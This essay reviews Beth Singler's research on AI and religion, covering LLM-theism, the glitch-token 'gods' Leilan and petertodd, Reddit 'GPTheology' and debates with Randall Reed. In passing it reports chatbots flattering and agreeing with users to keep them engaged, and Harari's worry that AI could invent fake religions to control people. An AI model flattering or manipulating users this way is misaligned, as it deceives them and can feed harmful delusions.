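Most people who find a god in a chatbot do not seem to need special prompts. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, a text connected with a talk she gave in London in July 2025, Singler writes that every week people send her examples of "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" they believe they have met. She attributes this partly to chatbots being good at conversation and tending to agree with their users, and partly to a human tendency to treat language as a sign of intelligence. She also compares it to the Barnum effect, which the psychologist Bertram Forer described in 1948. People often feel that a vague statement in a horoscope describes them in particular.

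The comparison with horoscopes probably understates what a chatbot can do. A horoscope gives the same message to everyone born in the same month, while a chatbot responds to what the user has just typed. Its answer can seem personal, and in a limited sense it often is, because the user supplied the details. This makes the experience easier to explain without a god, but also more persuasive than a horoscope.

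Singler discusses one such case, *LLM-theism*, at length. It is belief in gods that people meet through, or identify with, large language models. She credits the term to Matthew Watkins, who calls himself an "independent LLM cartographer/explorer". In 2023 Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow, head of the AI company Leap Labs, found that certain unusual *tokens* (the words or pieces of words that a model processes), including "petertodd" and "leilan", produced very strange replies. One reply spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Pictures generated from the two names seemed to show a dark "troll god" and a goddess of light.

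The likely explanation is that such tokens hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model had learned little about what to do with them. Watkins also knew that "petertodd" might come from online material about a cryptocurrency expert, but Singler reports that he still took the two figures as a sign of something transcendent. His position isn't contradictory, because the origin of a name doesn't settle what it refers to. But a model trained on a great deal of myth and fantasy can readily produce a dark god and a bright goddess, and a person looking for a pattern will remember the replies that fit. Watkins seems to have contributed less to his gods than Shanahan did to Maitreya-Claude, but he still chose which outputs mattered.

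A small community has since formed around these figures. It includes AI-generated priestesses and AI-generated professors of theology and religious studies, who discuss Leilan's messages, called "transmissions". Singler describes the professors' writing as "pseudo-etic". Anthropologists use *etic* for an outside observer's account of a culture and *emic* for an insider's, and these texts imitate an outsider's account. Singler removed the names from some essays attributed to "Professor Francis Albertson" of Trinity College, Cambridge, and sent them to theologian friends at Cambridge. They responded very negatively, and one called the first essay "too breathless and less than critical" and wondered whether AI had played a part in it.

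This was an informal test with a few expert readers, and Singler worries more about people who come across such a professor without any explanation. It also adds to her older argument that online talk can give a new religion an instant tradition. New religions normally have to wait for scholars to take an interest in them, as the Church of Assimilation perhaps hoped she would, but Leilan's followers can generate the scholars themselves.

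Singler develops the case in "What is a God?", a 2026 book chapter on the types of deities in "post-AI" religion. Her May 2026 CV lists two other chapters as forthcoming, one on the "moving event horizon" of AI new religious movements and one on AI, religion and neoliberalism. In November, Singler announced a "New Book Chapter!" on the *Books* page of her website. The headline doesn't name the chapter, but it could be either of the two forthcoming ones.

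### How new are the new gods?

Singler doesn't think the gods themselves are very new. In August 2026 she told Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that they "fall into existing templates and types of theism", even when people claim new revelations. She explained that generative AI reassembles parts of its training data, so its gods can look original to people who know little about religion or mythology. Leilan and petertodd fit this well, as a goddess of light and a dark god would have been familiar to most people in the ancient world. Maitreya-Claude, whose template Shanahan supplied by name, fits too.

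She also compared people who now mix AI with magical practice to the "techno-pagans" of the early internet, who combined an enthusiasm for technology with a concern for the planet. She concluded that "novelty should not be overstated". In the 2025 text she went back further, to the nineteenth-century mediums whose movement grew alongside the telegraph, and left open whether AI spirituality differs from these earlier cases in degree or in kind.

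Her earlier work gave technology a more active role. In the 2020 paper, she noticed that some users wrote about "algorithm gods" in the plural, although most of them probably came from cultures used to one God. She suggested that technology can shape belief, since each platform has a different algorithm. This is compatible with her later view, because polytheism is also an old template, and technology can affect which template people choose without giving them a new one.

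One of her arguments about which gods suit AI needs more revision. She told Farsight that a broad, ineffable God leaves plenty of room for AI, while a goddess as specific as Durga is harder to match because people would need a specific kind of AI to go with her. That may be true of an imagined superintelligence, but chatbots can play almost any character. In Shanahan's second conversation, Claude played Maitreya and then an incarnate Goddess after a prompt or two for each.

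That flexibility may be what is new. Singler told Ritter that AI is the first technology to come as a "designed personality". The telegraph only carried messages, and a medium at a séance had to supply the spirit's voice. A believer using a chatbot still does much to shape the conversation, as Shanahan's prompts show, but the chatbot answers without another human in the room, at any hour and for as long as the believer wants.

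## Does Singler expect AI worship to spread, and what harm does she see in it?

Singler expects AI to inspire more new religions, though she doesn't estimate how many people will join them. In *For many, AI is a religious experience* (2023), an interview for the US business programme Marketplace, Lily Jamali asked her whether AI could bring about new religions and practices. "Yeah, absolutely," she said. She said some people were already deliberately founding religions around the singularity, while others were asking a chatbot to write a religion from scratch, hoping that the result would contain something inspiring.

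Writing a religion with a chatbot takes only a few minutes. *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) mentions exercises in which chatbots invented faiths called The Path of Luma, Luminara and Luminarism. The names are so similar that the method probably produces less novelty than its users hope for. Writing a text is also easier than attracting followers, since Way of the Future had a doctrine for years without any known worshippers.

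In her March 2026 column *Thanks to AI, God fits right in your pocket*, written for a University of Zurich series, Singler argues that chatbots can trigger religious experiences and help new movements form without a founder, even when nobody intends it. In August she told The Economist that AI is fuelling "religious improvisation". The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026) presents this as the extreme end of a wider change, citing Theta Noir, a group awaiting a superintelligence called MENA that it expects to give humanity "the great upgrade".

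Neil McArthur (2023), a philosopher at the University of Manitoba, was bolder in *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, writing that religions devoted to AI were about to emerge and that people would inevitably come to see chatbots as higher beings. Some people now do, but it is less clear whether they amount to religions, and nobody seems to have a good count of them. Brown (2025), in *AIs awaken ‘demigods’ (or so they say . . .)*, reports that a moderator of a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts had banned more than 100 people whose chatbots had convinced them that they had "created a god or become a god". The moderator guessed that at least tens of thousands of people were affected, but runs a forum likely to attract them.

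The Economist cites a finding by CEFE AI, a research initiative of several faith-based universities, that religious queries make up about 5% of a public data set of millions of chatbot conversations. But a religious query isn't necessarily worship, since a Muslim might simply ask ChatGPT to explain an Islamic concept. CEFE AI also put 150 questions about grief, morality and other personal matters to 27 models. Religion came up in only 5–16% of the answers, while the people CEFE AI surveyed thought religious ideas would be relevant in 45–59% of cases. So ordinary chatbots don't seem to push religion on users, which fits Singler's view that users steer the conversation towards religion and the model follows.

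### Stimulation, simulation and "fake" religion

Singler told Marketplace that people worry about the "simulation" of religion as well as its "stimulation". AI stimulates religion when it leads people to new beliefs and practices of their own. As an example of simulation, she cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has suggested that AI might create fake religions to get people to do certain things, because it knows how to control them. She called this the more cynical and pessimistic side.

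A few weeks later she used "simulation" for something much milder. In Vernon's *AI: Simulation or inspiration?* (2023), an interview for the Church Times, her examples were a robot called BlessU-2, which gives blessings in several languages while its hands light up, and sermons that Lutheran churches had taken from ChatGPT. Some listeners found the message about not fearing death rather cold. Nobody was deceived, so simulation in this sense is fairly harmless. Harari's warning concerns only cases where people don't know who or what is behind their religion.

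According to Vernon, Harari argues that religions already rest on texts that supposedly came from non-human intelligences, so accepting a text from an AI is a small step. Singler objected that Harari sees religion mainly as serving social purposes, such as keeping moral order. She mentioned people who consider religion to be centrally about bodily practice and ritual knowledge, which a machine can't get from texts.

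This is a good reply to the idea that a clever enough text would make a religion. It is a weaker reply to the warning about control, since a swindler only has to be persuasive. The Economist cites a forthcoming study by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere in which conversational AI was "reliably more persuasive" than seasoned public speakers, including debating champions. The AI wouldn't need ambitions of its own, because a government or a company could use it to pursue theirs.

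"Fake" is also the word Singler queried at the Greenbelt festival. Singler and Eiviler mention an anthropologist's usual neutrality, and add that it wasn't clear whether the questioner meant fakes made by people or by AI. The neutrality is fair if "fake" means that the god doesn't exist. But the word can also mean that the people running a religion don't believe in it and use it to get money or obedience. That kind of fakery is close to what Harari fears, and an anthropologist could investigate it without taking any view about gods.

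### What the public expects

Singler (2023) wrote *Will AI Create a Religion?* because members of the public had asked her that question so often. She looks at answers from sources including social media posts, blogs, science fiction and interviews with people in AI. She found two broad approaches, depending on whether people think humans or gods make religions.

The first approach is to treat religions as made by humans and ask whether AI could also make one, or could inspire humans to make new ones, as natural phenomena and charismatic people have. The second is to treat religion as coming from gods and ask whether a machine could have a real religious experience. Singler and Eiviler put the Greenbelt worry, that AI will produce a false religion that distracts from the true one, under the first approach. It seems to belong under the second, because it depends on some religion coming from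 God.

They sort the answers into twelve types, nine of them versions of "yes" and three of "no". Most people were quite certain, which the two authors attribute to the way people give opinions online. The most interesting answers reach opposite conclusions from the same premise, that religion comes from a lack of intelligence or rationality. Some people conclude that AI will never have a religion, while others think it will because they expect AI to be just like us.

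Singler told Vernon that people's attitudes to AI and religion largely depend on what they already think of each. She mentioned *The Jesus Singularity*, a story by the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan about an AI that learns Christian values and wakes up believing it is the messiah. Istvan meant it as a warning about religion, since he thinks people can control AI. The article therefore offers a lot of evidence about the people who answered, but very little about whether AI worship will spread.

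### The people behind the god

Singler doesn't think new myths about AI are harmful in themselves. She told Marketplace that the harm comes when people trust AI as a "superagent", something like a god that can guide their lives, because this hides the humans who are making the decisions. People may then fail to notice the inequalities that AI makes worse. For example, if a ride-hailing driver has a bad week and thinks the company has changed how it shares out rides, it makes sense to complain or join a union. A driver who thinks the algorithm rewards virtue would sensibly try to be more virtuous instead.

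Singler pointed out to Vernon that people talk a lot about the jobs AI might take and far less about the hidden workers who now pretend to be AIs "for a pittance". She also worried that people will "self-automate", meaning they will stop thinking for themselves because they assume the computer knows best.

Whether humans make the decisions in the way Singler describes is less clear. She told Marketplace that behind the scenes there are only "very distinct decisions made by humans" about what the software should value. Randall Reed, a professor of religion at Appalachian State University, responded to one of her podcast interviews in an essay, *Gaps in Our Understanding*, which notes that even the creators of these algorithms don't understand how the algorithms reach their decisions. Both can be right, because engineers choose a system's goal and training data without choosing each result.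 A company is still responsible for what it releases, but there may be nobody who decided to send a driver's good fares elsewhere.

Religious language doesn't always hide the company, either. In the oldest tweet Singler collected for her 2020 study, from 2014, the user predicts that Trident chewing gum's Facebook updates will be "blessed by the Algorithm" because Trident has money. The user understood how the business worked. People who talk of blessings may be complaining about power rather than failing to notice it. Singler acknowledged that a much larger offline study would be needed to show how such tweets affect the way people talk in general.

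### Her comments in 2025 and 2026

Singler has since kept to this argument and added to the list of things that an AI god might hide. In her essay on identities and hope, she objects to AI because of the harm it does to the environment, its reliance on workers in poor countries, and its use of writers' work without asking them. She thinks the human tendency to see spirits in things is natural but may obscure these problems. She also worries about errors that are harder to spot than those of "Father Justin", a Catholic chatbot that recommended baptising babies in Gatorade.

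In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* (2025), Singler attributed the belief to "a combination of design choices and the human tendency to deify", and said that commercial interests had shaped those choices. A chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back. This is a stronger argument than the one she made in 2023, which placed the company out of sight behind the god. On the newer account, the company has helped to produce the god and could change the design.

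Religious metaphors may also affect how fast companies build AI. In *Will We Worship A.I.?*, McCabe summarises a podcast conversation with Singler about how "quasi-religious metaphors" add to the pressure to accelerate AI without limits. The wording is McCabe's, but it fits Singler's essay, in which she complains that policymakers talk about AI as "salvation".

Singler said little about harm in her March 2026 interview with Farsight. She described a spectrum between the metaphorical and the metaphysical, and said that nobody can prove where a given remark falls on it. When the investor Peter Thiel talks about AI and the Antichrist, for example, it is hard to tell how literally he means it. In the same month, DIZH's *Religious apps and AI*, a notice about her column, quoted her question "What use is a god in your pocket if he no longer answers?" Believers have always had to cope with a silent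 God, but a chatbot god can also stop answering because a company has retired the model or the user has stopped paying. Her question may therefore be another form of her hidden-humans argument.

The argument is weaker on direct harm to believers. Brown quotes a Reddit user whose friend's wife thought her AI would join her in the flesh and was more real than her husband or their two small children. The story is unverified, but Rolling Stone also reported in 2025 on people losing loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies". Singler responds by asking whether the concern would have become so public if the subject had not been spiritual, and whether the concern is left over from older fears about "cults".

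It's a reasonable suspicion for someone who has studied new religions since 2010. But TechRadar's reporter had spent months talking to people about their relationships with ChatGPT before turning to religion, so the press isn't interested only in spiritual cases. Even if the coverage is prejudiced, the family in Brown's column has a serious problem. Singler's remarks about flattering chatbots help explain how that could happen, though her remarks about inequality don't.

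### God, saviour and devil on Reddit

Cheres and colleagues call the treatment of chatbots as semi-divine oracles "GPTheology", and cite Singler's work as a forerunner of their own. They collected posts and comments from six Reddit forums, ranging from r/singularity to r/Christianity, 2,051 texts in all. They used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract the religious or spiritual points as 7,857 short statements. A clustering program repeatedly merged the most similar statements into broader ones until it had 29 "trees", each with a general theme at the root and users' statements as its leaves. They labelled the main clusters with elements of religion such as prophets, evil and life after death.

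| AI as | What people on the forums wrote | What they expect of it |
|---|---|---|
| God | One thread asks whether AI could become god | Knowledge or power without limit, at least next to ours |
| Saviour | Users discuss uploading their minds to "escape death" | An end to death, scarcity and work |
| Devil | A thread suggests that fusing brains with AI could create the Antichrist | Deception and the end of the world |

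Singler's account of harm applies whether people see AI as a god, a devil or a saviour. Those who see it as a god or a devil credit or blame it for what a company does. To those who see it as a saviour, present harms seem minor compared with what is coming. Cheres and colleagues worry more about individual users, who may trust a supposed oracle too much and become dependent on it or easy to manipulate. They want chatbots to state their limits, and schools to teach people about the biases and commercial purposes of these products.

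Their study is more useful as a catalogue of the stories in circulation, because it can't show how common any of this is. They searched for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "Church of AI", which were bound to turn up religious language, so their claim that it arose "organically" is too strong. They also searched for "I talk to ChatGPT every day" as a sign of prayer or ritual, though it could equally describe ordinary office work. They then used Llama to find spiritual points in the results. Some of the posts are plainly jokes, like the one from a user who is polite to AI so that it "will spare me" when the revolution comes.

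### The dispute with Reed

Reed and Singler disagree about whether the story of a god-like AI might come true. In *A New Pantheon*, Reed (2018) argues that thinkers and film-makers usually imagine AI as a wrathful, punishing god, and he traces this to Christian ideas about the apocalypse. He prefers the film *Her*, which he reads as imagining many AI gods instead of one. But he also writes, in a sentence Singler quotes, that a superintelligent AI "may become in fact an entity with god-like power". He thinks it would then endanger humanity and challenge religion.

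Singler replied in 2020 that Reed had missed how far such scenarios are products of apocalyptic cultures. She said the same of debates about *value alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to. She sided with Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that AI can play the part of God in modern hopes for a transformed world.

Reed could accept nearly all of this, since he had already traced the wrathful AI to Christianity. But the origin of a forecast doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began from something like a single atom, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. The evidence supported the theory despite that resemblance.

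The argument for taking AI risk seriously also doesn't need religious language. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that intelligence and goodness don't necessarily go together, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a stupid one like making as many paperclips as possible. People can dispute that claim on its merits. They can also test whether an AI system can prove a theorem or break into a computer, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the system a god. Reed recalls an old joke that intelligence is whatever computers haven't done yet, which people applied first to chess and then to Go. Such tests can't prove that god-like power is coming, but AI has improved enormously on them since 2020, and people can't dismiss that progress by pointing to the history of apocalyptic ideas.

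Singler's point is better as a reason to check the details of a forecast. People who grew up with stories about one God and a last judgement may too readily assume that there will be one AI, that it will arrive suddenly, and that it will bring either paradise or extinction. Each assumption needs its own evidence. She also has a good objection to the word "god-like". She told Farsight that AI fits the role easily only if one has a very simple view of God, as a being with unlimited knowledge and power. Many believers would agree, though a machine can be dangerous without being divine.

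Singler and Eiviler apply the same suspicion to more recent warnings. They quote a demand by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, that governments be willing to bomb illegal data centres, and remark that it sounds like the *Terminator* films. (Yudkowsky told Singler that he has no interest in that sort of science fiction.) They also discuss a "pause letter" as an example of "criti-hype", criticism that repeats exaggerated claims about the thing it criticises. But they confuse two documents. The sentence they quote, which calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, comes from a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that doesn't ask for a pause. The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute two months earlier. The difference matters because someone can think a risk deserves attention without wanting a pause.

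Reed and Singler agree more on practical matters than their exchange suggests. Reed thinks drivers and YouTubers use religious language because the algorithms have real power over them, not only because the algorithms seem mysterious. But he also thinks that people who use this language give up human responsibility for the state of the world, and he credits Singler with urging people to move beyond it.

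Singler leaves open whether AI will become as powerful as people imagine. In 2020 she wrote that the technology might never reach that stage, and that she was not trying to solve value alignment. In her later essay, she places herself between the "Doomers", who fear an AI catastrophe, and the "Boomers", who want to build AI faster, and says that her position shifts with the issue. She comes closest to the Doomers over the flood of machine-written text, which she compares to bindweed strangling human knowledge. This fear is about what AI is already doing, so it doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence.
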